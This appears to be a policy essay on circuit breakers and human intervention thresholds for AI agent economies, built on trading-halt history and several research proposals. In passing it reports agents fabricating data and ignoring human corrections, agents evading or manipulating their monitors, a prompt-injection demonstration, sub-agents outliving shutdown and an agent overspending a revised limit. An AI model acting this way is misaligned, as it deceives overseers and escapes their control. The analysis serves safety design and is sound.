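In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describe how an approaching trading halt can lower share prices even without panic. Their model has optimistic and pessimistic investors, and the optimists borrow to own more shares. In normal trading, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. A halt is dangerous for borrowers because they can't sell if the news gets worse, so the optimists repay their loans beforehand by selling shares to the pessimists, who buy only at the lower price they consider fair.

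For example, suppose optimists hold 90% of the wealth and value a share at $100, while pessimists value it at $80. The normal price is about $98, but it drops to $80 at the halt. If each group held half the wealth, the price would drop only $10, from $90 to $80. The drop is larger when pessimists hold a smaller share of the wealth.

The model also implies that data from before a circuit breaker existed will understate how often it trips. Suppose an index has a daily standard deviation of 2.5%, and regulators plan to halt trading if it falls 7% in a day. If prices follow a random walk, the index has a 0.5% chance of reaching that level on any given day, so they expect about one halt a year. If selling ahead of the halt raises the standard deviation to 3%, the chance rises to 2%, or about five halts a year.

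However, the model leaves out every problem that a halt might fix. Its market works perfectly until the circuit breaker closes it for the rest of the period. A 15-minute pause would trap borrowers much less.

### China's four-day trial

In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies, fell by 5%, and closing the market for the day if it fell by 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both levels, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, and the session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

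*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the trading halts delayed the market's adjustment to news and added to volatility. But Chinese shares had already crashed in 2015, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the circuit breakers.

The design probably made things worse. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the market for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had to hurry. The first US halts, in October 1997, had the same weakness. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and 24 minutes later the index reached the second level, which closed the market until the next day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and their advisers, says the low levels, the small gap between them, and the early close may have contributed to the selling. The current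 US levels are further apart, and the first two halts are brief.

The evidence from the four US halts of March 2020 is mixed. The MWCB Working Group found no support for a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and drew no conclusion about 20% because the market has never come close to it under the current rules. It noted that when prices fell further after a halt, they stopped at levels unrelated to the thresholds. That is some evidence that the 13% level didn't attract prices, but it doesn't show whether traders rushed to sell before the halt at 7%. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so traders had little time to rush. The findings also come from exchanges judging their own rules.

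Research by the WFE, the exchanges' trade body, tests the rush to trade before a halt more directly. It used detailed trading records and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of the opposite. It used records of E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market got closer to a halt, trading increased and prices became more volatile at an accelerating rate. But markets that have fallen a long way are usually volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the approaching halt added.

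Market-wide halts are too rare to settle the question. I think a rush is a serious danger when the threshold is tight and the halt is long, but much less of one when the threshold is wide and the halt is brief.

Designers can also reduce what agents gain by rushing to act before an intervention. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that halting trading at a set level of volatility, rather than at a set price, weakens the magnet effect. Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, and that he saw no obvious ones in March 2020. A fee that rises in small steps would also help, because an agent saves very little by acting before a small increase but may save a lot by acting before a full halt.

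### When only part of a market stops

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times, according to SEC staff. The S&P 500 was down about 5% at its lowest, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the price falls below that value, they buy the fund and sell the shares it owns. They can't do this safely if some of those shares have stopped trading.

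Suppose a fund owns ten shares last priced at $10 each, and trading in three of them is halted. If each of those three might be worth anything from $7 to $10, the fund is worth between $91 and $100. A cautious firm would offer less than $91 for it, or make no offer. The fund's price then falls far below the value of its holdings, which can trigger a halt in the fund too. That August morning, some funds briefly traded more than 20% below the previous day's close, although the shares they owned had fallen much less.

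An agent economy would have many such links. If the town stopped hotel bookings but the railway's agents kept selling tickets, travellers would have train tickets but nowhere to stay. The obvious remedy is to halt interdependent services together and restart them in a sensible order. Under current US rules, for example, other exchanges effectively wait to resume trading in a share until its main exchange has. With agents, someone would first have to find out which services depend on which, and those dependencies keep changing as the agents make new choices.

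### Fixing the wrong thing

Knight Capital's staff knew on 1 August 2012 that something had gone badly wrong but misjudged the cause. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how their mistake made the failure larger.

Knight sent orders to the market through eight servers. A technician had installed new software on seven of them and missed the eighth, which still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old program, so the setting now started the new program on seven servers and the old one on the eighth. Knight had also moved the part of the old program that counted completed trades, and never retested it. The eighth server therefore could not detect when it had bought enough, and it kept sending orders.

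While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. Going back to the last working version is often sensible, but here it left the old program on all eight servers, and the seven began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

Their monitoring and control systems didn't help. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control blocked orders when the account exceeded it. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly see where the shares were coming from. The main monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

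The best reply is that staff can disconnect a system without knowing what is wrong with it. Knight was losing money so fast that even a needless ten-minute disconnection would probably have cost less than ten minutes of looking for the fault while the system kept trading. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect, which a threshold fixed in advance would have provided.

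Somebody still has to find the fault before the restart, and this is harder when many agents are involved. Reid and colleagues give three reasons. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out. In the worst case, no single step was decisive because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions, as when the town's agents each held a second room.

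Agents may not change what they do even when people correctly tell them what is wrong. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment from mid-2025 in which four agents were organizing an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. After a halt, agents like these would start again from the same files and memories, so whoever restarts them has to correct the files too.

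### Central command or local judgement

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are nearly impossible to manage safely because they need two opposite kinds of control. When parts interact in unexpected ways, the people closest to the problem need the freedom to investigate and improvise. But in a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can act, so people have no time to improvise and have to follow central orders.

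| | Mostly expected interactions | Many unexpected interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act between failures | Post office: either kind of control works | University: local judgement |
| Tight coupling | Dam: central command | Nuclear plant: needs both |

A large agent economy would probably belong in the same category as the nuclear plant. An intervention threshold is a form of central command, and it is set before anyone knows what the failure will look like. Suppose a storm closes a neighbouring resort and 300 stranded guests need rooms tonight. Their agents' bookings take the town's total past the threshold of 700, and the clerk becomes a bottleneck just when speed matters. Any hotel manager could see that the rule should not apply, but giving managers the power to suspend it would also let them suspend it during a real failure.

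Researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organizations replied that some organizations manage both central and local control. In 1991, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described how US aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres switch between three ways of working. In quiet periods, people follow the chain of command. When work gets busy, decisions move to whoever has the most relevant skill. For known emergencies, everyone follows a rehearsed plan. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing.

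The reply is persuasive for carriers, but less so for markets. A carrier has one commander, constant training and a crew with the same goal, while the firms in an agent economy compete and may never have met. A carrier also has more slack than it seems, because a pilot who can't land can usually circle and try again. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documented a series of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, in an organization that also had strict discipline and plenty of money.

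The sailor's power to stop a landing is still worth copying. A stop is usually easier to reverse than a crash, so many people can safely have the power to stop agents, but only a few should be able to restart them. Any hotel or bank could stop its own agents without asking permission, and the marketplace would decide when they could return. But if many firms used this power separately, they could recreate the partial halts of August 2015. A firm whose services others depend on would need to warn its users and have a substitute ready.

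### Out of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine part of a job and leave people to take over when something unusual happens. The unusual cases are the hardest, but the operator has had little practice, and gets less as the automation becomes more reliable. When an unusual case occurs, the operator may also not know what the machine has been doing.

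On 1 June 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft could still fly, but the two pilots at the controls had no training in flying it by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognized what had happened. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

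Reid and colleagues warn that people who review large numbers of automated decisions come to trust them too much, then approve them by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge them. Similarly, a clerk who has not handled a booking for two years may no longer have the skill to take over if 600 agents stop at once.

One suggestion is to reserve a share of the decisions for people and plant known errors among the rest. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is seriously wrong. The reviewer would see a real error about once every 50 working days, too rarely to stay alert or learn from the errors. With two planted errors a day, the reviewer would see 100 in those 50 days. If the reviewer caught 60, the firm would know that its human check misses about 40% of such errors, and could decide how far to rely on it. This estimate applies only to the kinds of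 error that someone has thought to plant.

Practice also won't help much if an agent works against its reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might manipulate human reviewers or overwhelm them with requests. AI agents have sometimes interfered with their own monitoring.

### Agents that belong to somebody else

A well-trained team with the right diagnosis can still stop only the agents it controls. Even organizations that cooperate closely have trouble acting together. During the four US trading halts of March 2020, the regulated exchanges had a shared plan and an open phone line, but the futures exchange CME did not receive the automatic signal that stopped trading in shares. Its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in total during the four delays.

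Activity can also move to places with weaker rules or no monitoring. Subrahmanyam modelled a circuit breaker that would halt a large market and a smaller one together. Traders moved to the smaller market, so prices became calmer in the large one and more volatile in the small one. Someone watching only the large market would think the breaker was working. Agents can switch channels even more easily than traders can switch markets. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs tricked an agent into connecting to a chat service and taking messages from an attacker's program there. A marketplace can't pause dealings that have moved to a channel it doesn't run.

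An operator may also halt a cascade too late because most of the damage would fall on others. In the earlier cost rule, a missed failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, which justifies a halt once the probability of failure exceeds about 0.1%. But suppose the operator bears the whole cost of a false alarm, because its customers sue, and only a tenth of the cost of a missed failure. A missed failure is then only 100 times as bad for the operator as a false alarm, so it is sensible for the operator to wait until the probability reaches about 1%.

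The US exchanges avoid this problem for shares because they have all adopted the same halt rule. No exchange has to decide alone, and none loses business to a rival that stays open. Agent marketplaces could write a similar rule into their contracts. Reid and colleagues say that no standards body has yet brought the operators together, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a system-wide halt. An agreement would also have to cover several countries, since an agent can run in one, shop in another and pay through a third.

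### Stopping work that agents have passed on

Switching off an agent may not stop the work it started. The traveller's agent may have hired a search agent, which may have hired others to watch prices. Reid and colleagues warn that such sub-agents can keep running, with nobody in charge, after the agent that launched them stops. They recommend that every agent pass a shutdown order on to the agents it has launched.

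Passing a shutdown order from agent to agent works less well in long chains. Suppose an agent hires three others, each of them hires three more, and so on for four rounds, making 121 agents. If each order has a 95% chance of getting through to the next agent, about 20 agents keep running on average even if none of them resists, and about 15 of those are in the last round.

If the system kept the record of delegated work that Tomašev and colleagues call for, an overseer could stop each piece directly. Permissions could also expire. If every agent had to renew its permission with the marketplace every five minutes, a forgotten agent could run for at most five minutes more, and a lost message would stop an agent instead of leaving it running. But a fault in the renewal service would stop every healthy agent in the economy.

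An expiry time also makes agents check that their instructions still hold. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, notices the mistake during the negotiations and lowers the limit to $10,000. The intervention fails because the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes the deal for more than $10,000. Reid and colleagues would have agents check their authority again before every important action.

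Agents also need to be stopped at a safe point in their task. If a halt comes after an agent has paid for a flight but before it has booked the room, the traveller is worse off than if it had come before or after both purchases. The agent should either book the room or cancel the flight, but booking the room takes time and may spread the fault. A sensible compromise is to let agents complete small purchases they have already begun, and to freeze large payments at once.

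Tomašev and colleagues also call for safe ways to resume work if a halt turns out to have been unnecessary. Restarting needs care because requests pile up during a halt. Suppose a marketplace normally handles 1,000 bookings a minute and can handle at most 1,200. A one-hour halt leaves a backlog of 60,000 bookings. New bookings keep arriving at the normal rate after the restart, so the marketplace can clear only 200 old ones a minute and needs five hours to catch up. If agents send every request twice, 2,000 arrive each minute and the backlog keeps growing. The operator could let agents back in small groups and cancel requests that are out of date.

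### What else a halt stops

Stopping agents does more harm as they become more useful. A company that pays its staff through agents can't pay them during a halt, and a shop that orders its food through agents runs out. A halt may also stop measures that protect people from losses. Suppose a dealer buys $10 million of shares from a client and plans to sell futures straight away to protect itself if prices fall. If a halt arrives between the two trades and prices drop by 5%, the dealer loses $500,000.

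A long halt can do serious damage, as it did in Greece. At the end of June 2015, as depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, the government closed the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. This stopped the run, but it also kept businesses from paying foreign suppliers. The government did not lift the last restrictions on moving money abroad until September 2019.

The US bank holiday of 1933 went much better. President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country on 6 March and began reopening them a week later. The economist William Silber, in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009), found that by the end of the month people had returned about two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn during the panic. Silber credits a new law that led depositors to believe the government would back the reopened banks. The government used the halt to remove the reason for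 the run. A pause helps much less if nobody uses it to correct the fault or reassure people.

The exemption for essential activity proposed by Tomašev and colleagues would help only if agents couldn't label whatever they like as essential. An owner who wants to keep trading has an incentive to describe a speculative purchase as an urgent delivery. Exemptions would be harder to abuse if they depended on facts a bank can check, such as whether a payment goes to a registered employee and matches last month's wage. Hedges are harder to exempt, because a sale that protects one dealer from a falling price also pushes the price down for everyone else.

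## Is a human threshold better than the alternatives?

Halts can backfire or come too late, so the case for intervention thresholds depends on how they compare with other safeguards. The argument for them has four premises.

1. Agents' owners don't pay the full cost of the systemic risk they create.
2. Some failures move faster than people can deliberate.
3. People make better decisions about intervening before a crisis than during one.
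4. A halt usually costs less than a collapse.

If all four are true, people should fix the conditions for intervention in advance.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim that owners don't pay for systemic risk is the least doubtful of the four. Suppose a firm can earn an extra $1 million a year by letting its agents run with thin reserves, which raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion collapse by 0.1 percentage points. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the firm would bear only 1% of the losses, its expected share is $100,000 a year, so it takes the risk and everyone else loses $9.9 million a year on average. In *AI and systemic risk* (2025), scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, argue that such externalities justify regulation. But these externalities would justify taxing the firm $9.9 million a year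 for running thin reserves just as well as they would justify a human threshold.

Some failures happen too fast for people to deliberate, but so far these have done little lasting harm. The ESRB's advisers note that prices recovered quickly after flash crashes and that few institutions suffered. Crises that did lasting damage, like the one in 2008, unfolded over weeks or months. A threshold is most valuable against a failure that is both fast and hard to reverse. A run on a bank by AI agents would be one example, because a bank that has sold its loans at a loss can't get them back. A threshold would help less against a gradual loss of human influence, because an alarm set to detect sudden changes would miss it.

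People can weigh false alarms against missed failures more calmly before a crisis, without angry calls from owners whose agents are about to stop, but they know more about what is failing once the crisis begins. China's regulators had plenty of time to choose their trading halts and still had to suspend them after four days. It therefore makes sense to settle priorities in advance, including how much disruption to accept and who may stop the agents, and to decide which agents can restart only after learning what went wrong.

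A halt usually costs less than a collapse, but a threshold may cause many halts for each collapse it prevents. Suppose a $10 billion collapse would happen once every ten years, and halts prevent half the damage, saving an average of $500 million a year. If each false alarm costs $20 million, the threshold is worthwhile with up to 25 false alarms a year. If people come to depend on agents so heavily that each false alarm costs $200 million, it is worthwhile with at most two a year.

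The premises therefore support a brief automatic stop for failures that are fast, hard to reverse and visible in some indicator. People would then decide what happens next. Whether other safeguards would work better is a separate question.

### Approving every action

The most cautious alternative is to require a person's consent for every action, as Muse and Dots already do for purchases. Agents then couldn't empty a bank in minutes, because a person would have to approve each transfer.

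Having a person approve every action takes time. If each approval takes ten seconds, a shopper whose agent makes six purchases a day spends a minute a day approving them. A trading agent that sends 100 orders a second would need 1,000 people approving orders at once. This is why Breeden said that having a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic.

People may also approve too readily. The ESRB's advisers cite a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people who knew that advice came from an AI relied on it too much, following it even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. Approval also does not prevent harm that is invisible in any single action, such as the seaside town's double bookings.

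Breeden instead says that a human must be responsible for the model. In Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the June speech, Breeden compares AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched. The responsible person would not need to approve each order but would have a reason to set sensible limits.

Human approval still makes sense for actions that are rare, large or irreversible. A rule that a person must approve every payment above $10,000 is an intervention threshold applied to one agent.

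### Leaving it all to software

Software could instead decide both when to intervene and what to do. An AI monitor can read millions of transactions without fatigue, and it may detect a pattern that nobody thought to set a limit for. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some automated overseers may need the power to stop agents, because they can react faster than any person.

A monitor can fail for the same reason as the agents it watches. Suppose it catches 99% of failures, except those caused by a flaw in a language model it shares with the agents, which it always misses. If those make up a fifth of all failures, the monitor misses about 21 failures in 100 instead of one. Shared flaws are a realistic worry. The European Central Bank warns in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that firms and public authorities rely heavily on a small cluster of outside providers.

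A simple counter that stops trading at a fixed number is much less likely to share a flaw with a language model. US stock exchanges use one for their market-wide halts. An AI monitor could work alongside the counter by alerting people early or tightening a limit, and the counter would still work if the monitor failed to detect a problem.

Software also can't settle how much disruption a society should accept to avoid a collapse. Somebody has to choose that trade-off, even if only by choosing the data the monitor learns from.

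### Relying on officials' judgement

Officials who aren't bound by a fixed rule can respond to failures that nobody foresaw. When UK pension funds had to sell bonds in 2022, the Bank of England designed its purchases for that particular problem, which a rule written years earlier would probably have missed. A fixed threshold can also lead agents to rush to act before it is reached, and leaving the decision to officials avoids this.

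This flexibility causes delay. According to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons), Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank would tend to raise any concerns about AI first with the firms involved and then with regulators. That approach is sensible for a risk that builds over months, but it is too slow if the risk builds in minutes.

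Officials may also give in to pressure. In the 1980s, US regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, partly because politicians and the industry wanted them to. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with thresholds that bind regulators. For example, once a bank's equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over or close it.

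That rule made delay harder, but it depends on using the right indicator. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, because its official capital figures left out most of the losses on its bonds.

The best-known argument for simple rules in finance is *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a speech by Andrew Haldane, written with Vasileios Madouros, both then at the Bank of England. A dog can catch a frisbee without calculating wind and spin, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 large banks on the eve of the 2008 crisis. A bank's equity as a share of its total assets predicted failure better than the official measure, which weighted each asset by its estimated risk. A complicated rule has many settings, and with only a few past crises to learn from, those settings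 end up fitting details peculiar to those crises. Agent economies have even less history, which favours a few crude indicators over an elaborate index.

The analogy is limited because agents may learn to stay just below a simple threshold, whereas a frisbee doesn't change course to avoid the dog. Haldane and Madouros also wanted human judgement to accompany a shorter rulebook, with fewer, more experienced supervisors who had more discretion. For agents, this would mean a simple rule for the first halt and experienced people to handle the rest.

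### Making the economy less fragile

The most ambitious alternative is an economy that rarely needs to be stopped. It would not depend on timely warnings and could withstand failures nobody had predicted.

Tomašev and colleagues combine many such measures in four layers. The first is the design of the market, including fees, verified identities and limits on contact with the outside world. The second is a minimum standard for each agent, which must resist attacks and shut down when told to. The third is live monitoring by people and software, and the fourth is law, insurance and international agreements. Circuit breakers belong to the first layer, so a threshold is one defence among many in this proposal.

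If each layer misses one failure in ten and the misses are independent, only one failure in 10,000 gets past all four. Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers protect well only if their failures are largely uncorrelated, and using the same language model in several layers would make their failures more correlated. The proposal also needs some central infrastructure, such as a register of agents, and they warn that a powerful group or the agents themselves could take control of it and turn off the safeguards.

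#### Charging for risk

A charge on risky activity would address the unpriced risk directly. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, agents pay to add text to a shared database. An agent whose text is 95% redundant pays a high fee, because redundant text makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest very small taxes on dealings between agents, which would discourage floods of messages and rapid haggling.

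Economists have compared such charges with fixed limits. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman considered a regulator who is unsure how much firms gain from a harmful activity. Let *b* be how fast the gain from one more unit falls as activity grows, *d* how fast the harm from one more unit rises, and *σ*² the variance of the regulator's error about the gain. In the simplest case, the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

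*σ*²(*b* − *d*) / (2*b*²)

A tax is better than a cap if the harm rises gently, since it lets firms expand when the activity turns out to be unusually valuable, but a cap is better if the harm rises steeply. In the earlier selling-loop example, price falls became unlimited once agents owned 20% of the market. A tax meant to hold their share at 15% might leave it at 21% if owners valued their agents more than the regulator had guessed, while a cap would keep it from exceeding 15%. This is a good theoretical reason to use caps near a tipping point and taxes further from it.

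Transaction taxes have worked poorly in human markets. Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. The economist Steven Umlauf found that prices did not become less volatile, and that 60% of trading in the most active Swedish shares moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. AI agents could presumably move to an untaxed marketplace even faster.

#### Liability, deposits and insurance

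Liability makes owners pay after harm has happened. It is hard to apply when many agents contribute to one loss, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that the law already holds a company responsible as a single entity for what its employees do together. A bigger problem is that owners can lose no more than they have. A firm with $1 million in assets has little reason to care whether its agents could do $10 million or $1 billion of damage.

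A deposit that an agent loses if it misbehaves at least guarantees that some money is available. If cheating earns $1,000 and the overseer detects it 20% of the time, the deposit must exceed $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable. But deposits deter only misconduct, and nobody in the seaside town broke a rule.

Insurance could cover larger losses, and insurers could refuse to cover careless owners or charge them more. Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The average total is $10 million a year, and a fund of $20 million is enough in more than 99% of years. If a flaw in a shared model instead makes all 1,000 firms fail together once a century, the yearly average is the same, but the fund would have to cover $1 billion in a single year. Insurers would therefore have a reason to limit how many of their customers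 use the same model.

#### Variety, seals and steadier agents

Variety among models has had mixed results in simulations. Kohli found that it gave little protection against market-wide falls, and that varying the settings of agents' risk checks gave much more. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used simulations for the ECB to compare language models with agents that learn by trial and error. The trial-and-error agents coordinated well but were prone to something like bank runs. The language models had fewer runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. The ECB concludes that the design of an AI is a source of instability, because agents with the same goals in the same environment produced very different outcomes. A mixture of designs might therefore prevent a general run but make it harder to know where to set a threshold.

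A complete seal would make agents nearly useless, so Tomašev and colleagues prefer gates that monitor and limit what passes through. They would also divide the economy into compartments and route requests between them through a slow, monitored gateway.

Karten and colleagues' training experiment suggests that Breeden's idea of giving agents public goals can work in a toy market. But an owner may not want an agent that keeps buying in a crash while rivals sell. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same problem for safety in general, where careful agents lose customers to careless ones because they are slower and cost more, unless a trusted certificate lets them charge extra.

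#### Separating powers

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes institutions modelled on a constitution. Existing systems often let the same agent plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan would divide each task among three independent branches. One sets the rules, another does the work in protected hardware, and the third checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. Agents that break the rules lose their deposits.

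Checking work before an irreversible step would help where halts are weakest, since a halt can't reverse a payment. But the check adds delay and covers only one task at a time, so it would have missed the town's double bookings. The cross-border financial settlement that Ruan uses to illustrate the scheme is a design rather than a trial. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose token the scheme would use.

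#### What works with a threshold, and what replaces it

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. The table shows what evidence exists and how each measure relates to a threshold.

| Measure | Evidence | Main weakness | Relation to a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of models | Simulations, with mixed results | Agents may still share a selling rule | Complements it |
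| Delays and slower trading | Simulations, with good results | Slower service every day | Complements it by giving people time |
| Transaction taxes | Human markets, with poor results in Sweden | Activity moves elsewhere | Could replace its mildest steps |
| Sealed-off markets | Laboratory economies with play money | Agents can do little useful work | A complete seal replaces it for harm to outsiders |
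| Liability, deposits and insurance | Long use among people and firms | Shared blame and simultaneous losses | Complement it |
| Agents trained for stability | Toy markets | Owners may prefer more profitable agents | Complements it |
| Separation of powers | A design only | Slow, and checks one task at a time | Complements it for irreversible actions |

Only a complete seal removes the need for a threshold. The other measures make failures rarer or smaller, so a threshold would trip less often, as the cap on agents' trading did in Kohli's simulation. If resources are limited, this favors slowing agents down and varying their rules first, and keeping the halt for failures that still occur.

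### Where regulators stand in late 2026

In January 2026, a committee of British MPs accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The Bank rejected the charge in a letter the committee published in April. It said it was already running scenarios and simulations, including tests of herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

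Breeden went further in June and suggested studying market-wide kill switches, but proposed no indicator or level for triggering them. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

Hall also voiced more concern over time. In October 2025, Hall said the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Thirteen months later, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and leave markets short of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

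Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies. In June the FSB opened a consultation on how financial institutions should adopt AI and called on them to create safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). Its 12 practices include management oversight, testing and incident handling, Business Quarter reports. These are mostly tasks for individual firms, and a firm could do them all well and still sell at the same time as its rivals. The practices therefore complement a market-wide threshold but can't replace it.

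Bailey warned G20 finance ministers in an August letter that many countries lack protocols for managing advanced AI, and he called for coordinated ones (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*). Coordination will be difficult. The ESRB's advisers note that the EU authorities responsible for systemic risk have no power over AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. Some providers also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for AI developers.

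The same advisers think existing tools, such as circuit breakers and limits on borrowing, are broadly sufficient for the risks from AI if regulators refine them. They recommend phasing in new rules, because acting too early could hold back useful technology and acting too late could mean losing control.

Breeden also asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack, as in the Power Banking programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. A similar backup for services run by agents would make thresholds more useful, because a halt would do less harm. If the backup halved the harm from a false alarm, the probability of failure needed to justify a halt would also fall by about half, under the rule that compares false alarms with missed failures.
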